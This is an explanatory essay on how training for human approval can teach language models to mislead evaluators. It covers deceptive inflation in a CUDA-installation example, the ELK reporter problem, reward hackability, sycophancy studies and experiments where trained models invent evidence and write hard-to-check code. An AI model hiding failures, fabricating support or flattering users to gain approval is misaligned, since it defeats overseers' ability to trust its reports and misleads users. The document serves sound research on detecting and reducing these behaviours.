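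Making evaluators more suspicious does not always solve the problem. Suppose CUDA installs successfully only one time in ten. The best policy is then to stop after the drivers, for 1 point, since attempting the installation scores −2.5 on average even with honest logging. But no level of suspicion makes stopping look best to the evaluator. Below 83% suspicion, training favours discarding errors, as before. At 90%, the evaluator values the drivers-only log at −4.4 because it looks like a cover-up, so training favours an agent that attempts an installation it expects to fail, just to show that it isn't hiding a failure.

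### Two failures, at least one of them guaranteed

Lang and colleagues define both failures in terms of the evaluator's errors. A policy's overestimation error is the average amount by which its logs look better than the truth, counting cases where they don't as zero. Its underestimation error is the same for logs that look worse than the truth. The three quantities are linked:

apparent value = true value + overestimation − underestimation

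The definitions of *deceptive inflation* and *overjustification* compare a policy with a reference policy and do not refer to intentions. A policy shows deceptive inflation if it has more overestimation error and a higher apparent value than the reference policy. Discarding error messages is an example. A policy shows overjustification if it has less underestimation error and a lower true value. The agent that attempts the hopeless installation does this, and so does the paper's doctoral student, who spends the whole weekly meeting going through last week's work in detail. The supervisor is thoroughly informed, but there is no time left to plan what to do next.

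The main theorem compares a truly best policy that doesn't look best to the evaluator with a policy that looks best but isn't truly best. The second policy must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. This follows from the equation. The second policy has a higher apparent value and a lower true value than the first, so its overestimation minus its underestimation must be larger. Either its overestimation is higher, which is deceptive inflation, or its underestimation is lower, which is overjustification. The result also covers direct preference optimization, which trains the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model.

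The theorem doesn't guarantee that the two policies differ in any real task, and it sets no minimum for the damage. In the table, the deceptive policy is worth half a point less than honest logging but three times as much as stopping. A developer who knows about the suffix can end the deception by recording errors somewhere the agent can't suppress them, much as the white lines ended the robot hand's deception.

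The deception also depends on the evaluator not knowing what the agent has learned to do. The paper shows that if she knew the exact policy and reasoned perfectly about it, the policy's average apparent value would equal its true value. In the CUDA example, an evaluator who discovered that the agent always discards errors would treat every drivers-only log as a failure worth −5, and hiding errors would no longer help the agent. The researchers regard perfect knowledge of the policy as unrealistic, and it surely is for a large language model. But developers can study a trained model's habits and warn evaluators about them, so the evaluator's beliefs can change as the agent improves.

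The model leaves out one way AI systems can mislead evaluators. It assumes that what the evaluator observes depends only on the state of the environment, but real assistants also describe their own work. An agent can falsely write "all packages installed successfully", which is simpler than suppressing an error message.

### Correcting for what the evaluator missed

Standard RLHF goes wrong here partly because it assumes that the evaluator saw everything. A developer who knew what the evaluator had seen and how she interpreted it could try to infer her real preferences from her choices. Lang and colleagues prove that this sometimes works. In a second example, about installing the numerical package NumPy, the evaluator's choices determine the true values except for an irrelevant constant. Small errors in the developer's account of her beliefs cause only small errors in the result.

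In the CUDA example, even unlimited data and a perfect account of the evaluator's beliefs would not fully determine her reward function. A successful installation produces the same log with or without the suffix, so her choices reveal only the average value she gives to the two kinds of success, weighted by how likely she thinks each is. A reward function could give a very high value to success with the suffix and a low enough value to success without it to keep that average the same. It would fit her choices perfectly, but an agent trained on it would use the suffix every time.

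The researchers tried the correction in four simulated settings where standard RLHF had failed, and it led to the best policy in three. In one of those three, their theory predicted that some ambiguity would remain, and they attributed the good result to luck. The evaluator in these tests was artificial, and the researchers had specified its beliefs themselves. Nobody can yet specify a human annotator's beliefs this way, and people don't form beliefs about every detail of a complex environment.

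### Reporting the truth or reporting what people would believe

Another remedy is to ask the AI system what the evaluator can't see. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report from the Alignment Research Center, explain why this is difficult. In their example, an AI system guards a diamond in a vault. One network predicts what the vault's camera will show under a given plan, and the system chooses plans whose predicted video looks good to people. Some plans would replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera. To predict the video correctly, the network must in some sense represent the tampering. The developers therefore train an extra component, the reporter, to read the network's internal state and answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?"

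People have to supply the training labels, and they can do so only for cases they think they understand. Two different reporters fit such labels. The direct translator finds the part of the network's internal state that represents the diamond and puts it into words. The human simulator predicts what a person watching the video would conclude and gives that as its answer. The two agree whenever people judge the case correctly, so training on those labels cannot favour either one. When the video would fool people, the human simulator, unlike the direct translator, answers that the diamond is safe.

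When people make predictable mistakes in the labels, the human simulator fits the data better than the direct translator. Suppose that they label 10,000 cases and make 100 such mistakes. The direct translator disagrees with 100 labels and the human simulator with none. With 100,000 labels and the same error rate, the gap grows to 1,000.

The same reasoning applies to any model that learns from evaluators' judgements. Saying what is true and saying what the evaluator would believe earn the same approval when she judges correctly, but the second earns more when she doesn't. More ratings from the same evaluators with the same information cannot reverse this, so anyone who expects the model to learn honesty has to rely on something else.

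One possibility is to use labels from better-informed people. The report suggests having someone operate the vault, try to fool the people watching, and then label the case with what really happened. A reporter that simulates an ordinary observer would get these cases wrong. But one that simulates a very thorough observer, who checks for every trick a person could think of, would get them right and still miss tampering that relied on physics no human knows. Using AI assistants or debates to inform the labellers extends the range of tampering they can identify, but that range still has a limit. Like Cotra's ladder of evaluators, this approach offers no guarantee but could still be a great deal of progress.

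The other replies depend on inductive bias, the tendency of training to prefer some solutions over others that fit the data equally well. One such preference is for simplicity. The human simulator needs a model of how people reason, while the direct translator needs only a kind of dictionary between the network's concepts and ours. Christiano and colleagues object that the dictionary could become very large if the network represents the world in an alien way, for example as individual atoms. The complexity of human reasoning would stay the same, so the human simulator would eventually be simpler. The preference for simplicity must also be strong enough to outweigh labelling errors, because the translator fits the data worse wherever the labels contain predictable mistakes.

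Developers could instead penalise computation. The translator can reuse conclusions the network has already reached, while the simulator has to reason through the video as a person would. The report considers this approach much more promising, because its counterexample works only if imitating human reasoning on the training cases takes fairly little computation. It also considers checking whether answers are consistent across many similar situations. A reporter that mentions tampering only when a person could have noticed it will leave odd patterns. A sufficiently clever reporter could learn to avoid them, although the report calls its argument for this "very far from watertight". Later proposals met similar objections. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* discusses rewarding reporters whose answers vary with the network's internal state, but objects that the simulator could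 use that state as a source of random numbers.

Perhaps the strongest case for optimism, which Cotra reported in 2021, is that a model trained to answer checkable questions honestly will keep answering honestly when nobody can check. The human simulator and the direct translator differ only on cases that training never tested, and no theorem establishes which one training will produce. Christiano and colleagues found honest generalization plausible at first sight and noted that many AI optimists expect something like it.

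They rejected it as a solution because they required a training procedure to work in every coherent world they could describe, however unlikely. In their method, one researcher proposes a procedure and another tries to describe a world in which it fails, so working in 99 worlds out of 100 is not enough. The failures in the report therefore show that nobody had a procedure guaranteed to work, but they leave open whether ordinary training would produce human simulators. Christiano put the chance that a solution meeting this standard exists at about 50%. In 2024 Lang and colleagues still described the problem as unsolved. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from “Quirky” Language Models* (2023) takes an experimental approach, searching a model's internal activity for patterns that track the truth even when its output is false.

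### How accurate would approval have to be?

If approval ranked outputs accurately enough, developers could optimize it as hard as they liked. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) defines this condition precisely for any proxy for the true reward. A proxy is hackable if there are two policies that it and the true reward rank in opposite orders. If no such pair exists, a change that improves the proxy can never lower the true reward.

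Their example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each truly worth 1 point. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning both other rooms. A proxy that rewards the attic and the bedroom but ignores the kitchen is safe if the robot must either always or never clean a given room. It becomes hackable if the robot can clean a room with some probability. Cleaning only the bedroom then scores higher on the proxy than always cleaning the kitchen and cleaning the bedroom nine times out of ten (1 point against 0.9), although its true value is lower (1 point against 1.9).

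The general theorem covers all policies that may choose their actions at random, as language models do when they sample words. A proxy is unhackable here only if it ranks every pair of policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards gives every policy the same value. A policy's average reward is a weighted sum of how often it takes each action in each situation. Unless two such sums increase in exactly the same directions, some small change to the policy will raise one and lower the other. Such changes exist near every policy that leaves some room for randomness, so the result still holds if we consider only policies that are close to the best, or only those that are almost deterministic. But if the list of policies is finite, a useful unhackable proxy always exists.

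No human evaluator could meet the condition for the full set of policies, because she would have to rank every pair correctly, including pairs of terrible policies that no developer would ever train. Practically every approval signal is therefore hackable, including those used in training runs that made models more useful. Skalse and colleagues call their definition "arguably too strict" and write that hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking. The theorem rules out proving safety by this route, but it does not show how often approval training goes wrong or how badly.

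Laidlaw and colleagues proposed a looser definition in 2024, as *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) explains. They count a proxy as hackable only if the policy that maximises it does worse, by the true reward, than the policy developers started from. They apply this test to proxies that correlate with the true reward under the starting policy. If the CUDA agent used to stop after the drivers, training that taught it to install CUDA and hide the failures would have raised its true value from 1 to 3. Because the trained agent is an improvement, a definition based on losses alone would miss that it deceives its evaluator.

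### Capability changes two quantities

None of these results is about capability, so the widening premise needs a further argument that stronger models will have more errors to exploit. Simple arithmetic shows what that argument has to establish.

As an illustration, suppose that a share *q* of a model's answers is right and that evaluators always approve of right answers. Wrong answers get past them with probability *m*. The wrong share of approved answers is then

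(1 − *q*)*m* / (*q* + (1 − *q*)*m*)

If a model is right 60% of the time and evaluators rarely approve its mistakes, with *m* = 0.1, then 6% of its approved answers are wrong. If its mistakes become more convincing and *m* rises to 0.7, that share rises to 32%. For a model that is right 95% of the time, the share is 3.6% at the same *m* of 0.7. This model's approved answers are more reliable than the first model's were at *m* = 0.1, even though its mistakes are seven times as likely to be approved.

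Greater capability can raise both *q* and *m*, so the widening premise does not follow from capability alone. The odds that an approved answer is wrong equal *m*(1 − *q*)/*q*. If *m* rises sevenfold, these odds stay the same if the odds of a wrong answer before evaluation fall sevenfold. For the 60% model, that means becoming right about 91% of the time. Because *m* cannot exceed 1, approved answers are wrong no more often than answers in general, even if every mistake passes.

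People who accept the widening premise can reply that *q* will not keep rising, because users give stronger models harder work. A model that answers 95% of today's questions correctly may solve only 60% of the research problems its users bring next year, and evaluators are least able to catch mistakes on those problems. This reply is plausible, but it depends on which tasks people delegate as well as on the models. The illustration also counts all mistakes equally, and 3.6% could be worse than 32% if the remaining mistakes do much more harm.

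Training itself can change *m*. A model can gain approval with a right answer if it can solve the problem, but otherwise only by making a wrong answer more convincing. The pressure to fool raters therefore comes mainly from tasks beyond the model's ability, and a developer can reduce it by leaving those tasks out of training or by rewarding an honest "I don't know".

### From the best policy to the trained one

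Lang and colleagues describe the policy with the highest apparent value, but training may never find it. Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, argues that researchers routinely confuse the behaviour that reward favours with the behaviour and goals a trained system will have. In his account, reward strengthens whatever computations led up to it. If a developer rewards a robot for putting rubbish in a bin, training strengthens its routines for recognising rubbish and picking it up. The robot may later learn that a button delivers the reward, but it has no reason to press the button, because its habits and aims concern rubbish.

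Some reinforcement learning algorithms have been proved to reach the optimal policy, but only on the assumption that the system tries everything. Turner points out that a system acting in the real world can't do this, since trying every action once would soon destroy it. Like Yudkowsky, he uses evolution as an example, but to reject the argument that selecting for reward must produce systems that want reward. He adds that if the room is clean whenever a system gets reward, selecting for reward is just as much selecting for cleaning.

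In the discussion under the essay, Christiano replied that a model with a sophisticated understanding of the world will usually earn more reward by choosing the actions it expects to be rewarded than by trying to complete the task, so he expects training to select that approach over time. Steven Byrnes, another AI safety researcher, preferred the weaker claim that an agent "won't necessarily" try to maximise reward, since an agent whose early rewards closely track task completion may come to care about the task and then avoid experiences that would change its aims. Lukas Finnveden thought this less likely when reward always differs slightly from the intended goal, as in RLHF, where a model can almost always do a little better by working out which action will get the highest rating. Byrnes answered that other features of training, such as a preference for simpler solutions, can still favour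 a policy that earns slightly less reward.

Finnveden's point matters especially for chatbots. Turner wrote mainly about agents that start with no knowledge of reward, and said he had not yet analysed reinforcement learning on a pretrained language model. Such a model has already been trained on a lot of text about graders, examiners and customers before reinforcement learning starts, so it can already produce thoughts about what the evaluator will like, which training can then strengthen. This makes a motive of pleasing evaluators easier to learn than it would be for Turner's robot, though it doesn't show that models learn it.

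His objection weakens the prediction about behaviour much less. The CUDA agent, like the robot hand, doesn't need to want approval. If it sometimes adds the suffix and the resulting logs earn higher ratings, reinforcement will strengthen the habit, as Turner's own account implies. But this can happen only if the agent tries the deceptive action during training. A model trained on public code has seen many commands that discard error messages and will probably produce some, but it may never produce an elaborate plan to tamper with a camera, even if that plan would have scored well.

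## What human evaluators and reward models prefer

Researchers can test the error premise by offering people or a reward model two answers, one known to be worse, and counting how often they prefer the worse one. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, the founding study by researchers at Anthropic, began by checking whether deployed assistants were sycophantic.

### Five assistants in 2023

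The researchers tested Claude 1.3, Claude 2, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2, all trained with human feedback. They asked for comments on math solutions, arguments and poems, then asked again after adding that the user liked the text, disliked it, had written it or had not written it. All five adjusted their feedback to suit the user, although the text had not changed.

In a second test, the assistant answered a factual question and the user replied that he didn't think the answer was right. Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. GPT-4 correctly named China as the largest rice producer of 2020, then apologised and changed its answer to India, citing United Nations data. Assistants were also less accurate when the user tentatively suggested a wrong answer. Llama 2's accuracy fell the most, by 27%, and GPT-4's fell the least.

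The last test used 15 famous poems that every assistant could attribute correctly. When a user credited John Donne's "Song" to Sylvia Plath, Claude 2 analysed it as a poem by Plath. This is probably the clearest of the four results, because the assistant could identify the real poet. By contrast, an assistant may sometimes be right to reconsider after an objection, and the researchers call how much it should defer a nuanced question.

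Developers have since replaced all five assistants. *Sycophantic Praise* (2026) measured undeserved praise in newer models and found that it depended heavily on the subject. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave such praise in 41.9% of its responses on moral reasoning, but in only 1.3% on economics and 0.3% on chemistry. The rates on moral reasoning were 53.9% for GPT-5.4 and 67.7% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The difference between subjects may arise because evaluators can catch false praise more easily in chemistry than in ethics, or because developers can train models on chemistry questions with known answers.

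### What the human comparisons rewarded

To see whether human feedback could be a cause, the Anthropic researchers turned to HH-RLHF, a public dataset in which crowdworkers chose the more helpful of two responses. GPT-4 compared 15,000 pairs on 23 features, such as which response was more truthful, more empathetic or closer to the user's beliefs. The researchers then fitted a logistic regression, which has the same form as the usual formula for choices but builds the difference in score from the features:

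P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + … + α₂₃φ₂₃))

Each φ is +1 if response A has more of the feature, −1 if B has more, and 0 if they are equal. The weight α measures how much the feature counts when everything else is equal. Using 23 labels, the regression correctly predicted 71.3% of the crowdworkers' choices outside its training data, nearly as many as a reward model with 52 billion parameters trained on the same data, which predicted about 72%.

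Matching the user's beliefs was consistently one of the best predictors of which response won, though not always the best. The effect was modest, since no single feature changed the chance of winning by more than about six percentage points. A change from 50% to 56% corresponds to a reward gap of 0.24 on the log-odds scale. In the simple model with one fixed reward for endorsing a belief and another for correcting it, this gap would raise endorsement from 30% to 35% at β = 1 and to 59% at β = 5.

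That calculation assumes the two responses are equal in every other respect, which is impossible when the user is wrong. The response that matches a false belief is also less truthful, and in the regression, truthfulness also raised the chance of being preferred. The two effects therefore work against each other. An average over the whole dataset can't show which is larger, so the researchers also ran a direct test.

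### Convincing answers to common misconceptions

The researchers collected 266 misconceptions, about half from TruthfulQA and a podcast that debunks health fads. They sorted these into eight levels of difficulty by the probability Claude 2 assigned to each being true. In each prompt, a user stated the misconception and asked for a comment. The responses were a bare correction, a correction with an explanation, and a sycophantic response that argued for the misconception. To make the sycophantic responses persuasive, the researchers generated 4,096 for each misconception and kept the one that a reward model scored highest.

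The reward model used to train Claude 2 scored the sycophantic response above the bare correction for 95% of the misconceptions. This comparison favored the sycophantic response, which had been chosen over thousands of others, while the bare correction explained nothing. The model usually scored a correction with an explanation above the sycophantic response, but on the hardest misconceptions it still scored the sycophantic response higher 45% of the time. Shapira and colleagues later tested other reward models and found that they scored sycophantic responses higher on 30–40% of prompts.

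Five crowdworkers then compared each sycophantic response with a correction that included an explanation. They tended to prefer the correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. The comparison put the corrections at somewhat of a disadvantage, since nobody had selected them for persuasiveness. The researchers wanted to approximate what a highly capable but sycophantic model might write, so their result is better evidence of how people judge such a model than of how often they prefer falsehoods in everyday use.

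### Mixed effects of optimization

Claude 2's reward model could thus favour a false answer, but optimizing for its scores did not make every kind of sycophancy worse. The researchers drew 32 responses per prompt from a version of Claude 1.3 trained only to be helpful and kept the highest-scoring one. Stronger selection made the responses less likely to repeat wrong attributions or adopt a user's wrong answer. During the reinforcement learning that produced Claude 2, however, the model became more likely to repeat wrong attributions and to give biased feedback.

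The same reward model pushed attribution errors in opposite directions in the two cases, although in the theory the reward decides the direction of change. However, the starting models differed, and reinforcement learning trained on its own mix of prompts, so some of its effects on the test prompts must have come through generalization. The researchers also suggested that effects were mixed because agreement is only one of several qualities the reward model scores highly. They left the interaction between the reward model and the optimization method to future work.

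They also scored the responses with the same reward model after adding a short exchange in which the user asks for truthful answers and the assistant agrees. Selecting responses by these scores consistently produced less sycophancy. The reward model's parameters had not changed, so it must already have contained information about truth that its ordinary scores did not fully use.

In a harder test, researchers instructed a model to be sycophantic and kept the best of 4,096 responses to each of the most difficult misconceptions. When Claude 2's reward model selected the responses, about 75% of those selected were still sycophantic. With an ideal judge that always preferred a truthful response, about 25% were, presumably because the model had produced no truthful response to those misconceptions. The reward model's errors therefore accounted for the difference of about 50 percentage points.

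*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* also reports that sycophancy was present before reinforcement learning began. The researchers concluded that earlier training probably contributes to it. But they observed that a reward model that strongly penalized sycophancy should have trained it out, and sycophancy remained.

In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) attribute sycophancy much more to the earlier stages of training. They ran three sycophancy benchmarks on successive checkpoints of OLMo 3, Tülu 3 and SmolLM3, openly documented models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. After learning from written examples, but before any preference training, every model already had at least 92% of the sycophancy score it had afterwards. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average.

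This limits how much sycophancy can be attributed to raters, at least in small open models. It doesn't show that raters are unbiased, because in many of OLMo 3's preference pairs no rater had chosen between agreement and correction. The result also depends on the test. Yang and colleagues found that the rate at which OLMo 3 gave up a correct answer under escalating rebuttals rose from 60.5% to 63.8%, whereas Blank and colleagues had found a much larger rise with their own test. Someone also had to choose the written examples, and may have done so partly because they were pleasant to read.

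### Agreement in three preference datasets

Bhattacharjee and colleagues measured raters' preference for agreement across a much wider range of material, including claims about morality and about the users themselves. Their grader placed each response on a seven-step scale from strong challenge to explicit validation. It matched human experts about 92% of the time on whether a response's agreement was inappropriate. The table gives the margin, in percentage points, by which people preferred the more validating response.

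| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid, factual | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested, factual | +9.8 | +7.8 | +1.1 |
| Contested, moral or interpersonal | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid, moral or interpersonal | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

The two responses in a comparison were often equally validating. Excluding those ties, people chose the more validating response about 59% of the time in HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, and 52% of the time in Community Alignment. Some of this preference is reasonable, such as when a factual claim is valid. It is harder to justify for moral claims in Chatbot Arena, where it was strongest when the claim was invalid.

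The datasets also differ in how the margin changes with the stakes of the claim. In Chatbot Arena it rises from 7.8 points for low-stakes claims to 16.3 for high-stakes claims, while in HH-RLHF it falls from 12.5 to 2.9. An earlier study that Bhattacharjee and colleagues cite found more flattery and face-saving in preferred than in rejected responses across four datasets, but the differences were again small.

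These figures show that a bias exists and how large it is for particular people with particular instructions. They can't show that the bias is irreducible, because nobody in these datasets was trying to reduce it. The low margins in Community Alignment suggest that much of it could be reduced. But the table omits errors that deceive both the raters and the grader, because the grader can only count a preference as mistaken if it recognises the claim as invalid.

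When a language model is the judge, its instructions can create a similar bias. Bhattacharjee and colleagues searched a list of 3,602 values for 20 that would lead an automated judge to favour sycophantic responses. The 20 included empathy, supportiveness and social harmony. They then trained a small Llama model for 1,000 steps on the judge's scores. The model showed 2.95 percentage points more inappropriate agreement when the judge's instructions emphasised these values than when they suppressed them. Values chosen at random had effects in both directions, so the result shows that well-meant instructions can encourage sycophancy, but not that they usually do.

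### Advice about one's own conduct

A model that gives personal advice can flatter the user without saying anything false. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) calls this social sycophancy, meaning excessive affirmation of a user's actions, perspective or self-image. A model can flatter a user even while disagreeing with her, as when she says she thinks she did something wrong and it answers, "You did what's right for you."

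The researchers tested 11 models from 2025 and earlier, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and DeepSeek-V3. The abstract states that the models affirmed users' actions "49% more often than humans", which refers to percentage points. For 3,027 general requests for advice, the paper gives the gap as 48%. The preprint, *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), reports that human advisers affirmed the action in 39.1% of cases and the models in 87.4% on average, with a range of 77.2% to 94.3%. The models were therefore more than twice as likely as humans to affirm, whereas a 49% increase on the human rate would have brought them only to 58%.

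These rates leave out replies that took no explicit stance, which made up 68.5% of human replies and 57–86% of model replies, depending on the model. With them included, people explicitly endorsed the action in 12% of replies and GPT-5 did in 39%, while the smallest Mistral model and the Qwen model endorsed it about as rarely as people did. The clearest difference is that people openly disapproved in 19% of replies, while no model did so in more than about 7%. The human replies came from newspaper-style columnists and top-voted Reddit comments, so they may be blunter than the advice most people get from friends.

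The models also judged 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a dispute. They sided with the writer in 51% of cases. The human rate was 0% only because the researchers had selected posts that the forum's users had condemned. Another dataset contained 6,560 statements about harmful or dishonest acts, such as forging a supervisor's signature. The models affirmed 47% of them on average, again counting only explicit stances. A different test presents the same dispute from each side, which removes the need for a correct verdict. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) reports that in a study of 11 models, the models affirmed whichever side the user took in 48% of cases.

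In *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models*, Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025) objected that research on sycophancy does not evaluate how people perceive it. Cheng and colleagues studied these perceptions in three experiments with 2,405 participants. In two of them, participants imagined being the person Reddit users had judged to be at fault in a dispute, then read a reply that either took their side or told them they were wrong. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict of their own with a version of GPT-4o over eight rounds. The researchers had instructed the model to treat the participant's conduct as either justified or unjustified.

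People who received the flattering response rated themselves more in the right than people whom the model had criticised, by 62% and 43% in the imagined disputes and 25% in the real ones. They were also less willing to apologise, put things right or change their own behaviour, by 28% and 21% in the imagined disputes and 10% in the real ones. In messages to the other person in the dispute, 50% apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of the people the model had criticised.

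Participants also rated the flattering model's responses 9–15% higher in quality. In the experiments that compared AI responses alone, they reported 6–9% more trust in the model and were 13% more willing to use it again. These figures compare the averages of separate groups, since no participant compared the two versions directly. The confidence interval for the live conversations allows a rough estimate of how often the flattering version would get the higher rating. If the ratings followed a bell curve and one person were picked at random from each group, the person who talked to the flattering version would have given the higher rating about 59% of the time.

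The imagined disputes are less realistic than the live conversations, but they are better evidence on the error premise because the flattering response contradicted a human consensus. The live conversations were about real conflicts that were deliberately chosen to be ambiguous, and no one established who was at fault, so a participant who disliked being condemned may have been right. The researchers also acknowledge that they had no neutral condition. Their results show that people prefer support to criticism, but not whether they prefer flattery to a tactful answer that treats both sides fairly.

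### Inattention, validation and inability to judge

The measured bias combines errors with different causes. An evaluator may choose the worse answer because she is careless, because it is what she wants to hear, or because she can't tell that it is worse. A remedy for one cause may not help with the others.

Collecting more votes reduces errors from random carelessness. If five independent raters each choose the better answer 70% of the time, their majority is right 84% of the time. But pooling makes the data worse if a persuasive falsehood leaves each rater right only 40% of the time, because the majority is then right just 32% of the time. Hurried raters can also share a bias, such as favoring longer or more confident answers. In that case developers need to give them more time, better pay or shorter tasks. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* lists pooling more people's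 preferences as a possible remedy, but none of these studies varied time or pay, so it is unclear how much of the bias is due to inattention.

If raters prefer flattery because they want validation, the remedy is to change who judges or what they judge. An independent annotator has no stake in the user's dispute, but participants in the imagined disputes preferred the flattering response even though they were only pretending to be the person in the wrong. The HH-RLHF crowdworkers were also told to choose as if they had written the requests themselves. Hiring annotators may therefore achieve little if developers tell them to stand in for the user. Developers could instead ask which answer gives better advice to everyone involved in the dispute, or collect the rating a month later.

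Telling people that a response came from an AI system seems to do little to reduce the influence of flattery. Cheng and colleagues told some participants that a reply came from a person and others that the same reply came from an AI system. Those told it came from an AI system trusted it less, but the flattery influenced their judgement just as much. Participants in the live conversations also had trouble recognising flattery. About 7% of those who talked to the flattering version spontaneously described it as objective or unbiased, compared with 8% of those who talked to the critical one. The researchers suggest that preferences might change if people could see that a response was sycophantic, but they did not test this.

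The crowdworkers who judged the misconceptions had not written the prompts, so they had no stated belief of their own to defend. Their problem was that they had no internet access or other way to check facts, and some of them probably shared the misconceptions. Concentrating harder would not have shown them which answer was true, and equally uninformed replacements would have had the same problem. They needed reference works, relevant expertise or some form of assisted evaluation.

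Of these causes of error, only inability to judge should grow as models become more capable than their evaluators. Carelessness and vanity don't depend on the model's capability, though a stronger model might flatter more skilfully. The experiments on advice are strong evidence that users reward flattery, but they give little support to the widening premise. The results on misconceptions support it slightly more, since people's choices became less reliable as the questions got harder. But the researchers measured difficulty by Claude 2's own uncertainty, so the hardest questions were ones on which the model was also uncertain. The widening premise concerns questions that the model can answer but its evaluators can't judge.

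## Experiments on whether training teaches models to mislead annotators

Wen, Zhong and colleagues tested the exploitation premise in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), which they presented at the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) in 2025. They trained models for approval on problems with known answers and counted how often people accepted wrong answers before and after the training. A later re-examination of their code has put part of the result in serious doubt.

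### Two tasks and three training rewards

The reading task used QuALITY, a set of questions about passages that average about 5,000 tokens, the word fragments that language models process. The researchers gave each question two answer options, the correct one and the most tempting wrong one. Three to five readers, working without a time limit, had determined the correct answer. The model had to choose an option and argue for it.

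For the programming task, the model wrote Python solutions to problems from APPS, a collection of hard programming exercises. The problems have an average of 34 automatic tests each, and a program counted as correct only if it passed every test for its problem.

Both tasks used small models with about 7 billion parameters, Llama 2 for reading and DeepSeek-Coder for programming. Current assistants are far more capable, so the experiment is better evidence of what approval training can do than of how often these assistants mislead people.

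The researchers first trained the models on written examples, then with reinforcement learning. For QuALITY, they tried a task-specific reward model, trained on evaluators' judgements of answers and arguments in an earlier study, and a general one, trained on 38,716 comparisons by Chatbot Arena users.

APPS had too few human ratings to train a reward model, so the researchers imitated a human evaluator. In a pilot study, people checking programs had written an average of 2.4 simple tests for each one. The researchers therefore gave a reward of 1 to programs that passed the two easiest tests for their problem and 0 to all others. This reward's correlation with people's verdicts (0.59) was nearly as high as the correlation between different people's verdicts (0.63), and higher than the correlation between people's verdicts and actual correctness (0.49).

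Only the task-specific reward model had learned from annotators. Chatbot Arena collects users' votes, and the programming reward involved no human ratings at all.

### More approval without more correct answers

Evaluators then judged outputs from before and after the reinforcement learning, without knowing which were which. For QuALITY, 35 freelancers (mostly teachers, writers, editors and students) had three minutes per question and could consult the passage. For APPS, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes per program and could run it on tests they wrote. Evaluators in both tasks earned more money for correct verdicts.

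| Task and training reward | Change in approval (percentage points) | Verdicts that were wrong | Wrong outputs accepted as correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| QuALITY, task-specific | +6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| QuALITY, general | +9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| APPS, two easiest tests | +14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness hardly improved in any of the three cases. *The Policy Cliff* (2025), a theoretical paper on how rewards shape a model's behaviour, reports that correctness fell by 1.8 points with the general QuALITY reward. The increases of "24.1%" and "18.3%" in the original study's abstract are percentage points and come from the last column of the table. That column compares the two versions of the model only on problems that both got wrong.

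Even before the training, the QuALITY evaluators were wrong more than 40% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing between the two options. After the model was trained with the task-specific reward, they were wrong more than half the time. Three minutes is far too short to read a passage of several thousand words, so they had to depend heavily on the model's argument.

Carelessness doesn't explain the change. The QuALITY evaluators used their full three minutes with both versions of the model, and the programming evaluators spent slightly longer on programs from the trained version (558 seconds, against 540) and wrote slightly more tests. The result also didn't come from a few gullible people, since error rates rose for 71% of the QuALITY evaluators under the task-specific reward, 76% under the general reward, and 90% of the programming evaluators. With only ten people, though,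 the programming result is barely statistically significant (p = 0.049).

Wen and colleagues found that both versions of the reading model invented evidence, but the trained version did so more convincingly. On a question about open-access publishing, the trained version supported the wrong answer with made-up statistics, and the evaluator cited them as the reason for agreeing. The earlier version sometimes argued for one option and then defended the other, which made its mistakes easy to catch.

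The trained programming model wrote fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, so evaluators had trouble reading its code and relied on their own tests. One of its programs passed every test its evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the official ones. The earlier version's program for the same problem passed 58.3% of the official tests but failed the evaluator's first test, so the evaluator had good reason to prefer the less correct program.

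To check whether the imperfect rewards were responsible, the researchers also trained models on actual correctness. Correctness rose, and people's acceptance of wrong outputs increased much less than under the imperfect rewards. On QuALITY, however, this control rewarded the model for choosing the correct option, regardless of its argument. Training therefore didn't favor more persuasive arguments, and evaluators often found the arguments unconvincing. The control doesn't show what would happen if well-informed evaluators read the arguments and rewarded the ones they found convincing.

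### The missing passages

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, re-examined the experiment for ICLR's blog track after originally planning to build on it. When they repeated the QuALITY training with the general reward, they got a similar result, with the reward model's scores rising while accuracy fell somewhat. But they noticed that each trained model chose a single letter, either A or B, in about 98% of its answers. Even the original study's starting model chose B 88.5% of the time. This made them suspicious, so they checked the code.

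They found two problems with the reading task. First, neither reward model received the passage. Each received only the question, the two options and the model's argument, so it could judge whether the argument sounded plausible but not whether the passage supported it.

Second, the training code cut the passages to 482 tokens, about a tenth of their average length. Chandna and colleagues gave GPT-4o the full and shortened versions and asked whether the shortened one still contained enough to determine the answer. GPT-4o answered no in about 86–88% of cases.

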